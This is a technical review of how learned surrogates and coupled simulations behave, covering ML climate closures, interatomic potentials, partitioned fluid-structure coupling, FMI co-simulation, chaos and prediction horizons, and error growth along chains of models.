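Heuer and colleagues moved a network trained on ClimSim into ICON, a different climate model with a grid of about 158 kilometres. The network also predicts its own error. ICON uses the network when the predicted error is low, its conventional convection scheme when the error is high, and a blend of the two in between. The version that best matched observed rainfall at each latitude used only the network when the predicted error was below the 10th percentile of the validation data, and only the conventional scheme above the 60th. When the network had been trained with noise, ICON ran stably for 20 years with either the blend or the network alone.

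In one-year tests, several versions matched observations better than the conventional scheme on some measures. The largest improvement in water vapour, about 0.25 in $R^2$, came from a network that had the heavy conservation penalty and the lowest offline score. Versions with large gains on one measure often did worse on another. The comparison somewhat favours the conventional scheme, because ICON's developers had tuned the rest of the model to work with it. However, the network roughly doubles the computing time, so only better accuracy would justify using it.

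Sarauer and colleagues retuned ICON separately for their network and for the conventional scheme. Over ten years, the two versions reproduced the observed climate about equally well. The network removes two uncertain parameters, which leaves less room for compensating errors, but it didn't systematically reduce ICON's biases. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes another ICON version with a formula learned from data, and also stresses the need to recalibrate the learned part together with the existing schemes.

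### Seasons and climates outside the training data

Climate models have to predict conditions that no observation includes. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, tested this cheaply by training ClimSim networks on one season and testing them on the others. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error by that of a network trained on the test season:

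$$e_r(i,j) = \frac{\text{error in season } j \text{ after training on season } i}{\text{error in season } j \text{ after training on season } j}.$$

Across 336 networks, this ratio tended to rise as the seasons became more different, for every design and region. The tests were offline, so they don't include any further damage from feedback. A separate experiment with small networks that predict monthly rainfall suggests that changes of season are a reasonable stand-in for climate change. In three of four regions, the networks that did best under a change of season also did best under the change in climate between 1979–1988 and 2019–2025.

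Sarauer and colleagues' network, trained only on data from January, seems to do less well in other seasons. After tuning, its mismatch with observations equalled the conventional scheme's in January (0.14 for both), but in July it was 0.47, compared with 0.21 for the conventional scheme.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also compared ways to predict the sunlight and heat reaching the ground. A formula with 38 adjustable parameters transferred best between seasons but was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. Separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the relevant inputs, were more accurate than the formula and transferred better than ordinary networks. Existing physical knowledge helped the models extrapolate, as it did with turbulence closures.

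NeuralGCM has had the hardest online test so far. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran it through a 36-year simulation with observed sea temperatures, then ran it again with all seas 2 or 4 degrees warmer. They used an existing version of the model, trained on data from 2001–2018, and compared the results with those of seven physics-based models.

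| Change per degree of ocean warming | Physics-based, +4 °C | NeuralGCM, +2 °C | NeuralGCM, +4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 °C | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

These global averages are impressively close for a model so far outside its training data, especially at 2 degrees. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to NeuralGCM's lack of land feedbacks. That doesn't obviously explain why the shortfall grows between 2 and 4 degrees, although the shortfall grew much less in a separate set of one-year runs.

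NeuralGCM does worse on circulation. In the physics-based models, the southern jet stream moves about 0.4 degrees of latitude towards the pole for each degree of warming, but in NeuralGCM it moves 0.6 degrees towards the equator. NeuralGCM also cools the air high above the tropics far too much, probably because it learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. In recent decades the lower atmosphere warmed while the stratosphere cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide increased and ozone decreased, but the network receives neither gas as an input. The association works well for recent decades but fails in simulations that warm only the seas.

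### Learned forces between atoms

Learned interatomic potentials, the networks that supply the forces between atoms, are among the most widely used surrogates. Researchers train them on quantum calculations of the energy and forces in many small arrangements of atoms. Their energy errors are usually a few millielectronvolts per atom, compared with a typical thermal energy of about 26 millielectronvolts at room temperature. Their force errors are usually tens of millielectronvolts per ångström.

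Most networks calculate the energy and differentiate it to get the forces, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy but not that the energy is right. Xiang Fu and colleagues compared many potentials in *Forces are not Enough* (2022) and found that low force errors didn't reliably lead to good simulations. Some networks with accurate forces produced unstable simulations, in which atoms moved into impossible positions.

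An offline test can miss errors that are rare but still occur many times in a simulation. If a network gets one force in a million badly wrong, a test with 1,000 arrangements of 100 atoms, which checks 100,000 forces, has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such error. A simulation of 100 atoms for a million steps calculates 100 million forces, about 100 of which would be badly wrong. A single bad force may push the atoms into arrangements where the network is even less accurate.

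*Universal* potentials, which cover most of the periodic table, have a more systematic error. Bowen Deng and colleagues reported in 2024 that three of them underestimated energies and forces at surfaces, at defects and along the paths of moving ions. The training data mostly contained atoms near their resting positions, where the forces are small. A little extra training on the material of interest largely corrected the error. The copper potential that made cracks heal similarly underestimated a fault energy. Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering*, list extrapolation as a frequent weakness of learned models of materials.

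A common remedy is to train several networks, run a simulation and look for arrangements of atoms where their predictions differ. Researchers recalculate those arrangements with quantum mechanics and add the results to the training data. This finds many gaps in the training data, but networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

### Neural operators and weak baselines

A *neural operator* is a surrogate that maps one whole field to another, such as the present state of a flow to its state a second later. The best-known design, the Fourier neural operator, splits the field into waves, multiplies the longer ones by learned numbers, and adds them back together. It repeats this several times, with a simple nonlinear step in between. "Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations", which introduced the design in 2020, reported that it was up to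 1,000 times faster than conventional solvers.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim found 76 articles claiming that machine learning beat a standard numerical method at solving a fluid-related equation. Of these, 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline. They argued that a fair test should use an efficient conventional solver and compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also found signs that researchers rarely publish negative results.

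The first condition matters because coarsening the grid can itself save a great deal of computation. For a typical two-dimensional flow solver, a grid eight times coarser reduces the computation about 512-fold, since it has 64 times fewer points and needs eight times fewer time steps. A network that is 500 times faster than the fine-grid solver but only as accurate as the coarse-grid solver therefore has no advantage over the coarse-grid solver.

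Johannes Brandstetter, replying in the same journal in 2025, agreed that fair comparison is a problem and called for harder benchmarks. A better defence of the field is that some surrogates do work that conventional solvers can't do quickly on any grid. Quantum forces are an example, because there is no coarse-grid solver to use instead. McGreivy and Hakim's count doesn't cover such cases, or learned closures for clouds, where the alternative is an uncertain scheme rather than an accurate solver. But their standard is still useful for judging them. The comparisons by Sarauer and colleagues and by Heuer and colleagues are fairly strong by that standard, because both use a properly tuned conventional scheme. Both show much smaller benefits than those in headlines about neural operators.

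### What a certified error bound can cover

The easiest guarantee is statistical. If a surrogate stays within a set error in all 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Inside a simulator, the surrogate helps determine its own inputs, so the guarantee no longer applies once feedback begins. Heuer and colleagues' predicted error is a useful warning but not a bound, because it comes from a network trained on the same data.

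One could bound the surrogate's error over a whole range of inputs by testing a fine grid of them and bounding how much the surrogate and the true answer can vary between grid points. Sarauer and colleagues' network has only eight inputs, but testing 100 values of each in every combination would take 10<sup>16</sup> tests, and the ClimSim networks have hundreds of inputs. Software can instead prove limits on a small network's output over a whole range of inputs, but this bounds the error only if there are also proven limits on the true answer.

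For some equations, a third method checks each answer after the surrogate has produced it. Take steady heat flow along a bar of length 1 with fixed temperatures at the ends and a conductivity of at least $a_{\min}$. Putting the surrogate's temperature $\hat u$ into the equation leaves a remainder $r$, and

$$\|u - \hat u\| \le \frac{\|r\|}{\pi^2 a_{\min}},$$

where the bars denote the root-mean-square over the bar. With $a_{\min} = 1$ and a remainder of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.01, regardless of how the network arrived at its answer. The answer must match the end temperatures exactly, and the remainder must be known along the whole bar, not only at a few points. This kind of bound works well for stable, linear problems. In a chaotic flow, the constant grows so fast with time that the bound soon becomes useless.

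Each of these methods bounds the surrogate's error relative to the equations or solver it replaces, not relative to the real system. A learned cloud closure has no exact equation to check against, so at present modelers can guarantee only simple properties of it. For example, Sarauer and colleagues' rule against negative amounts of water holds for every input at every step, but it doesn't limit the error in the amount of rain.

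## Coupling separate solvers through time

Engineers often simulate a flexible wing with two programs, one for the airflow and one for the structure, which exchange pressures and deflections at set times. They call this *partitioned coupling*. They could instead solve the equations for the airflow and the structure as one system, but they would have to give up two programs that specialists have spent decades developing and testing.

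The solvers exchange data at the end of each *time window*, which may contain many of a solver's own time steps. In *parallel* coupling, both solvers compute the window at the same time, each using the other's data from the previous window. In *serial* coupling, one solver runs first, and the second uses the first solver's new results. Only the first solver then uses old data, but each solver is idle while the other runs.

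Either arrangement can run each window once (*explicit* coupling) or repeat it with updated data until the exchanged values stop changing (*implicit* coupling). Running each window once takes far less computation, but it leaves the pressure and the deflection slightly inconsistent with each other.

### Energy from held inputs

The simplest single-pass scheme holds each input constant throughout the window, which is how a simulated wing gains surplus energy. The surplus is easy to calculate when one solver moves a mass and another calculates the force on it from a spring of stiffness $k$. Suppose the spring is stretched by $x$ at the start of the window, and the mass then moves by $\Delta x$. With the force held at $kx$, the mass loses $kx\,\Delta x$ of energy to the spring, but the energy stored in the spring rises by $kx\,\Delta x + \tfrac12 k(\Delta x)^2$. The simulation therefore gains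 $\tfrac12 k(\Delta x)^2$ in every window, whichever way the mass moves.

If a wing flexes once a second and the solvers exchange data every hundredth of a second, the oscillation grows by about 10 percent a second, or 2.7-fold in ten seconds. This is equivalent to negative damping of 1.6 percent of critical, about the same size as the real damping of many metal structures. The simulation could then show *flutter*, a self-sustaining oscillation, in a wing that is actually stable. Exchanging data ten times as often reduces the growth to 1 percent a second.

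### When iteration diverges

Repeating the window removes this error only if the repetitions converge. Suppose a force of 10 newtons pushes a submerged 2-kilogram panel, and has to accelerate 3 kilograms of water along with it. The correct acceleration is 10/5 = 2 metres per second squared. The fluid solver calculates the total force on the panel as $F = 10 - 3a$, and the structural solver calculates $a = F/2$. Starting from $a = 0$, the solvers produce accelerations of 5, −2.5 and 8.75, which get further from 2 each time.

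The errors are −2, 3, −4.5 and 6.75, so each exchange multiplies the error by −1.5. In general, if each exchange multiplies the error by $-r$, the iteration converges when $r$ is below 1 and diverges when $r$ is above 1. For the panel, $r$ is the mass of the water divided by the mass of the panel.

*Relaxation* fixes this by mixing the new value with the old one. With a weight $\omega$ on the new value, the error becomes

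$$\omega(-re) + (1-\omega)e = \big[1 - \omega(1+r)\big]\,e.$$

The iteration now converges for any $\omega$ between 0 and $2/(1+r)$, and $\omega = 1/(1+r)$ removes the error in one step. For the panel, this weight is 0.4, and the first relaxed value is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2, which is the exact answer.

### The added-mass effect

A single-pass scheme has no repetitions to relax. The fluid force at each time step comes from the structure's previous acceleration, so the factor $-r$ applies from one time step to the next. Shorter steps don't help, because $r$ doesn't depend on their length. This is the *added-mass effect*, in which the fluid a structure moves acts like extra mass.

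Causin, Gerbeau and Nobile (2005), in *Added-mass effect in the design of partitioned algorithms for fluid-structure problems*, analysed it for a simplified artery, a thin elastic wall around an incompressible fluid. They proved that a representative single-pass scheme is unstable at every time step if

$$\frac{\rho_s h_s}{\rho_f\,\mu_{\max}} < 1, \qquad \mu_{\max} = \frac{L}{\pi\tanh(\pi R/L)}.$$

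Here $\rho_s$ and $h_s$ are the density and thickness of the wall, $\rho_f$ is the density of the fluid, and $L$ and $R$ are the length and radius of the vessel. The numerator is the wall's mass per unit area, and the denominator is the largest mass of fluid per unit area that the wall has to move in any pattern of motion.

For blood in a vessel 6 centimetres long with a radius of 1 centimetre, the scheme can be stable only if the wall has a mass of at least 3.98 grams per square centimetre, far more than a real artery has. In numerical tests with time steps of 0.1 and 0.01 milliseconds, the scheme became unstable almost exactly at this limit. Lengthening the vessel to 10 centimetres raised the limit to 10.46 grams per square centimetre. Above the limit, the scheme can still be unstable if the wall is very stiff, but shorter time steps then make it stable.

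Wings are usually safe from this effect. By a rough calculation, a wing 5 metres from front to back has to move about 24 kilograms of air per metre of span, while an airliner's wing weighs hundreds of kilograms per metre. Causin and colleagues note that engineers use single-pass schemes successfully for aircraft. Air's compressibility also helps by keeping the added-mass effect more local, as *A stable partitioned FSI algorithm for incompressible flow and structural shells* (2013) explains.

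No density ratio is safe for every problem, however. For stiff plates, *Numerical investigations of the fluid-structure interaction of a NACA0012 airfoil* (2018) reports that the effect was negligible when the structure weighed ten times as much as the fluid it displaced. But *A stable added-mass partitioned (AMP) algorithm for elastic solids and incompressible flow* (2018) found the traditional scheme unstable for a thick elastic ring 200 times as dense as the fluid. Refining the grid is the usual way to check a simulation, but enough refinement made the scheme unstable for even heavier solids, probably because a finer grid leaves less mass in the solid's outermost layer.

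### Quasi-Newton methods and other remedies

A real interface has thousands of values and many patterns of motion, each with its own $r$. If the wall in the 6-centimetre example has a mass of 3 grams per square centimetre, the two largest values of $r$ are about 1.33 and 0.41. A weight of 0.43 removes the error in the first pattern in one step but leaves 39 percent of the error in the second.

*Quasi-Newton* methods use the results of earlier passes to choose a better correction. For the panel, an input of 0 gave 5 and an input of 5 gave −2.5. On the straight line through these two results, input and output are equal at 2, so two passes are enough to find the answer without knowing $r$. With thousands of values, the software stores the inputs and outputs of earlier passes and finds the combination of past changes that best cancels the remaining mismatch. The software does not need access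 to the equations inside either solver.

Other methods make a single pass stable by changing what the solvers exchange. In a *Robin* condition, the fluid solver receives a combination of the wall's velocity and the force on the wall, instead of the velocity alone. *On the stability of a loosely-coupled scheme* (2019) derives a stability condition for one such scheme, relating the time step, the weight in the combination and the added mass. *Insights into the performance of loosely-coupled FSI schemes* (2021) describes another, by Burman and Fernández, that is stable at any time step. For rigid bodies, *A stable partitioned FSI algorithm for rigid bodies and incompressible flow* (2016) couples the body's equation of motion to the fluid's pressure calculation, which keeps the scheme stable even for a body with no mass. These methods avoid repeated passes, but they require changes to the fluid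 solver.

### Exchanging curves instead of single values

preCICE is a software library that connects existing solvers and handles the exchange, including relaxation and quasi-Newton corrections. Up to version 2, it kept only the last value from each window. Rodenberg and Uekermann (2025), in *A waveform iteration implementation for black-box multi-rate higher-order coupling*, describe a newer method in which each solver supplies the values from all its time steps. preCICE fits a smooth curve through them, and the other solver can read the curve at any moment in the window.

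They tested it on two masses joined by springs, with a separate solver for each mass. With single held values, halving the window and all the time steps only halved the error. With cubic curves, the same halving cut the error up to 16-fold, until the less accurate solver limited the accuracy.

With the time steps fixed, making the window ten times longer, from 0.01 to 0.1, hardly changed the error but raised the average number of passes per window from 3.1 to 5.2. Shortening the window to 0.005 made the error more than 100 times larger, because one solver then took only a single step per window, too few for a cubic curve. For an elastic flap in a flow, exchanging data every ten steps instead of every step required 38 percent more passes per window, but there were a tenth as many windows, so the total number of passes fell. None of these small academic tests includes a structure as complicated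 as a wing.

### The Functional Mock-up Interface

Carmakers and other manufacturers often have to join models that suppliers built in different commercial tools. The *Functional Mock-up Interface* (FMI) is a free standard for this, and FMI Project (2025) counts more than 250 tools that support it. According to the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*, each model is packaged as a *unit*, a ZIP file that contains compiled code, source code or both. The file also describes the variables that other programs can use, how they depend on one another, and which optional features the unit supports. A supplier can therefore deliver a working model as compiled code without revealing its equations.

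In *co-simulation*, each unit usually has its own solver. A *coordinating algorithm* in the importing program sets each unit's inputs, advances the unit by a given time step, reads its outputs and passes them to the units that need them. It also determines the order in which the units run, the length of the steps and whether to repeat them.

Version 3.0, released in 2022, added arrays, binary data and better support for simulated electronic controllers. It also allowed a unit to stop partway through a step when an event occurs, and introduced *clocks*, which synchronize events across units. Most releases since then have been *layered standards*, which extend version 3.0 for particular uses. One for network communication reached version 1.0 in July 2025, and the FMI Project's 2026 releases include beta versions of layered standards for structured data and for references.

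Units that all conform to the standard can still give a wrong result when coupled. One cause is an *algebraic loop*, in which two outputs depend on each other at the same instant. For the panel in water, the acceleration depends on the force from the water, which in turn depends on the acceleration. The unit descriptions can reveal the loop, but the coordinating algorithm has to solve it. Simple iteration diverges in this case, and using the acceleration from the previous time step causes the added-mass instability.

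Events that occur between data exchanges cause a different kind of error. Suppose a controller has to move a flap when the load on a wing exceeds a limit, and the units exchange data every 10 milliseconds. If the load crosses the limit after 2 milliseconds, the controller reacts 8 milliseconds late. If the load falls back below the limit before the next exchange, the controller doesn't react at all. Even if the wing unit can stop at the crossing, other units may already have finished the step. They then need *rollback*, which means restoring a saved state and repeating part of the step. Implicit coupling also needs rollback, but FMI makes it optional, and a unit connected to physical equipment can't do it.

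The standard also doesn't specify how to resolve an event that involves several units. Hansen, Gomes and Kazemi show that software can infer a strategy for resolving such events from the units' interfaces. Vanommeslaeghe, Gomes and colleagues (2024) wrote that nobody had shown that the new event features could faithfully reproduce DEVS, an established mathematical formalism for systems that change through discrete events.

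### Ocean and atmosphere in climate models

Most climate models run the ocean and the atmosphere as separate programs that exchange averages over time windows of an hour or more, running each window only once. *Stability Analysis of Interface Conditions for Ocean-Atmosphere Coupling* (2019) notes that researchers have studied the stability of such coupling much less than that of fluid-structure coupling. One can isolate the coupling error from all other errors in the model by repeating each window until the two programs agree and comparing the result with that of a single run.

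Marti, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Schwarz iterative method to evaluate ocean–atmosphere coupling schemes*, evaluated coupling schemes in a French global model over five simulated days. With parallel coupling every hour, the error in the hourly change of sea surface temperature exceeded 10 percent in about half of all cases. Just after sunrise and just before sunset, it exceeded 100 percent in 45 percent of cases, because the ocean model was receiving sunlight from an hour earlier. Running the atmosphere first reduced the error to less than 1 percent in 97 percent of cases. These percentages are relative to hourly changes in sea temperature, which are usually small, so a large percentage error can be a small error in temperature.

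Errors in the air can be much larger. Schüller, Lemarié and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying coupling errors in atmosphere-ocean-sea ice models*, used a version of the European model EC-Earth that simulates a single column of air and water. In a four-day run at a Pacific station, the air temperature was off by about 1 degree at some point under all three single-pass schemes. Most of the error disappeared when they switched off the mass-flux scheme for convection. That scheme sorts the lower atmosphere into distinct types, so a slight change in sea temperature can change the type and abruptly alter how much heat the scheme moves upwards.

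Sea ice made convergence harder. In the newest model version, the iteration converged in only 13 of 84 two-day Arctic runs. Schüller and colleagues traced the failures to a rule that abruptly makes ice less reflective when its surface reaches 0 °C. Near such a jump, a tiny change in one program's output can cause a large change in the other's, however small $r$ is elsewhere. After they replaced the jump with a narrow, smooth transition, 81 of the 84 runs converged. Compared with the converged runs, a single pass got the ice surface temperature wrong by up to 4.7 degrees after two days.

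The column model takes its large-scale winds from stored data, so these tests don't show how much coupling errors affect the average climate. Running every window even twice doubles the computation, which is too much for long climate simulations. But short tests can reveal faults in the coupling, as they did with the ice rule, which causes no such failure when the ice model runs alone with fixed inputs.

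## How errors grow through time and along a chain of models

An error that enters a simulation at a join or through a closure may fade, or it may grow until the forecast is useless. In a *chaotic* system, almost any small error grows roughly exponentially with time. Errors can also grow as they pass from one model to the next, even if no model in the chain is chaotic.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

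Suppose two simulations of a chaotic system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart. After a time $t$, the distance between them is about

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, define it as

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\,\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0},$$

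which is the average growth rate of a vanishingly small error over a very long run.

A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T}$ equal to $\Delta$ and solving for the time gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If $\Delta$ is the typical difference between two states picked at random, $T$ is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than a random pick.

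Better data extends the forecast horizon slowly, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the starting accuracy. If errors grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every two days, a starting error of 1 percent of the tolerance gives a horizon of 9.2 days. Each tenfold reduction in the starting error adds only 4.6 days. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) notes that the horizon also depends on the accuracy of the computation. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so even with perfect data, rounding would end this forecast after about 74 days.

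### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

The formula still allows a forecast of any length if the starting error is small enough, as in the three-variable model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than this model because it contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this stronger limit on forecasting the "real butterfly effect".

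Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, gives a short version of the argument. Assume that an error in small eddies spoils the eddies twice as large in about the time that an eddy takes to turn over. In turbulence, an eddy of size $\ell$ moves at a speed proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$, so its turnover time is proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Each halving of size therefore multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, or 0.63. If the largest step takes a time $\tau$, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after

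$$\tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1 - 0.63} = 2.7\,\tau.$$

Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever shorter times, and the total never exceeds $2.7\tau$.

The result depends on how the wind's energy is divided among scales. If the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the inverse of size) is proportional to $k^{-p}$, the time for each step is proportional to $k^{(p-3)/2}$. The sum is finite only if $p$ is less than 3 (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, *Upscale and downscale error growth*, slides, 2017). In the atmosphere, $p$ is about 3 for wind patterns wider than roughly 400 kilometres and about 5/3 for smaller ones. At $p = 3$ every step takes equally long, so the case for a limit depends on the smaller patterns.

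According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's calculation is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a spectrum of $p = 5/3$. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used two-dimensional equations to argue the opposite, that interactions among many scales can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

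Valadão and colleagues reconcile the two kinds of limit by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error. For wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, their formulas give a Lyapunov exponent of about 300 per second. Making the starting error ten times smaller would then extend the forecast by about 7 thousandths of a second, and only while the error in the wind is below about 6 centimetres per second. Larger errors grow more slowly, at a rate proportional to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the size of the error. The forecast horizon then becomes proportional to $\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2$, where $\Delta$ is the largest error tolerated and $\delta_0$ is the starting error. Cutting the starting error from 10 percent of the tolerance to 1 percent therefore lengthens the forecast by 1 percent.

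Errors would arise even from a perfect start, because the random thermal motion of molecules constantly creates new differences. In a simplified turbulence model, Valadão and colleagues found that a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies shrinks at first, because viscosity damps it. The disturbance from a butterfly's wingbeat could therefore become indistinguishable from thermal noise before it had time to grow.

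The evidence for a finite prediction horizon in ordinary weather comes from scaling arguments and simulations. Whether the Navier-Stokes equations strictly have such a horizon is a separate mathematical question, which Palmer links to the Millennium Prize problem about whether smooth, unique solutions exist.

### How far ahead weather is predictable

The familiar two-week limit on weather prediction predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues and collects several later estimates. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) gives another estimate, made with the physics-based model ICON.

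| Basis of the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Errors that double every five days in a 1960s model | about 2 weeks |
| Today's starting errors cut tenfold, middle latitudes | about 15 days |
| Nearly identical runs of models with storm-resolving grids | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| ICON, until the spread reaches a quarter of its maximum | 12–13 days |
| Ensemble forecasts, which average out random errors | about 23 days |

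The estimates differ partly because they use different tests of when a forecast stops being useful. Those from nearly identical runs also assume a perfect model, so *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) describes the results as an upper bound.

Today's forecasts haven't reached the limit set by the butterfly effect. Their starting errors are large enough to grow directly at the scale of weather systems. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would take over once those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Better observations of large-scale weather should therefore still improve forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly suggest that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of smaller weather features.

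### AI weather models and the missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether six AI weather models reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. They ran five forecasts per model, with starting differences a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In ICON, a physics-based model run on a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not show this rapid growth. Their errors grew at the same modest rate however small they were. If real errors behaved this way, the weather could be predicted arbitrarily far ahead by making the starting errors small enough.

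Some of the other models showed faster growth, but not in the rainy areas. Selz and Craig attribute this growth to numerical noise, probably from the reduced precision of graphics processors. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when the models ran on an ordinary processor. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors.

Vonich and Hakim draw a more optimistic conclusion from AI models. They took GraphCast forecasts for 2020 and used the weather that followed to adjust each starting state and reduce the later error. Over 732 forecasts, this cut the ten-day error by 86 percent. In a smaller set with longer optimization, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim infer that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

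Simple overfitting probably doesn't explain the result, since each starting state contains only 1.6 percent as many numbers as the month of weather data it was fitted to. But the optimization can compensate for GraphCast's own faults, which may be why the adjusted states reduced the four-day error by 62 percent in GraphCast and only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to contain the small motions in Lorenz's argument, so the model can't be used to measure how strongly they affect the real atmosphere. Nobody can yet find such a starting state before the weather has happened.

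In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues proposed that coarse training data explain both why AI models are accurate and why they lack the butterfly effect. Their clearest evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. Networks with the same design, trained on all the variables at every time step, showed rapid error growth and forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately.

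Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with a one-hour step showed butterfly-like error growth and was useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is weaker because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can accumulate more error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the one-hour version produces too much variation at the smallest scales, and they don't claim that it has the real butterfly effect.

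*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four AI models designed to produce a range of forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the expected spread and did not catch up. The other three started with about the right spread, so there was no fast growth left to observe at that scale. Chen and colleagues, like Selz and Craig in their main tests, used a single starting date, 26 June 2021.

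A model can forecast accurately and still misrepresent how errors grow, which matters when linking models. For example, a coarse model can predict large-scale weather well because it represents the average effect of small motions, yet greatly overestimate how much a more accurate starting state would improve its forecasts.

### What remains predictable in a chaotic system

Long-run statistics can be predictable when individual states aren't. A simple example is the rule

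$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

for numbers between 0 and 1. On average, a small error doubles at each step, so an error of one millionth ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. But for almost every starting value, $x$ spends exactly one third of the time below 0.25.

Weather averages are more complicated, but they can also be predicted further ahead than the weather on a particular day. ECMWF reports skilful predictions of the Madden-Julian oscillation, a slow pattern of tropical rain, up to about 27 days ahead. It can predict monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño several months ahead, because the ocean changes slowly. Chaos therefore doesn't rule out climate prediction. A wrong cloud closure, however, can change the statistics a model predicts.

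Conserved quantities are even more reliable. Two frictionless double pendulums whose energies differ by 0.1 percent soon swing in completely different ways, yet their energies still differ by 0.1 percent an hour later. The energy also limits how fast each weight can move, and an engineer can use that limit without knowing where the weights are.

Control can keep a system predictable by repeatedly correcting it. Suppose the position error of an unstable machine doubles every second. Without control, an error of one millimetre would grow to about a kilometre in 20 seconds. If a controller measures the position every second to within a millimetre and immediately removes the measured error, the remaining error never exceeds 2 millimetres. This holds only while the sensor works and the motors are strong enough. A one-second delay between measurement and correction would double the limit to 4 millimetres.

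### Errors along a chain of three models

Suppose one model predicts rainfall, a second turns rainfall into a river level, and a third turns the river level into flood damage. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the largest errors the three models make, respectively, when their inputs are correct. The *gain* $L_2$ is the most the river model's output can change per unit change in rainfall, and $L_3$ is the most the damage model's output can change per unit change in river level.

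The rainfall is wrong by at most $e_1$. The river model magnifies this to at most $L_2e_1$ and adds its own error, so the level is wrong by at most $e_2 + L_2e_1$. The damage model magnifies that error and adds its own, which gives

$$E \le e_3 + L_3(e_2 + L_2e_1) = e_3 + L_3e_2 + L_3L_2e_1.$$

With $L_2 = 4$, $L_3 = 5$ and errors of one unit each, the worst case is $1 + 5 + 20 = 26$. Halving the rainfall model's error lowers the bound to 16, while halving the damage model's error lowers it only to 25.5.

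If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel. With a typical (root-mean-square) size of one unit each, the total has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2 + 20^2} = 20.6.$$

This number is not a bound. If each error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the total has a magnitude of 26 a quarter of the time and a magnitude above 20.6 half the time.

The same formula applies to errors over time, because a simulation runs one model repeatedly, using each step's output as the next step's input. If each step adds an error of at most $e$ and has a gain of $L$, the error after $n$ steps is at most $e(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$. With $L = 1.1$ and $e = 1$, the bound passes 137,000 after 100 steps. With $L = 0.9$ and the same $e$, the bound never exceeds 10, which is why stable systems allow bounds that hold for all time.

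### Shared causes and feedback

Errors in a chain often have a common cause, such as a faulty rainfall record used to calibrate both the rainfall and river models. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical total becomes $\sqrt{426 + 250\rho}$, which is 23.5 for $\rho = 0.5$ and the full 26 for $\rho = 1$.

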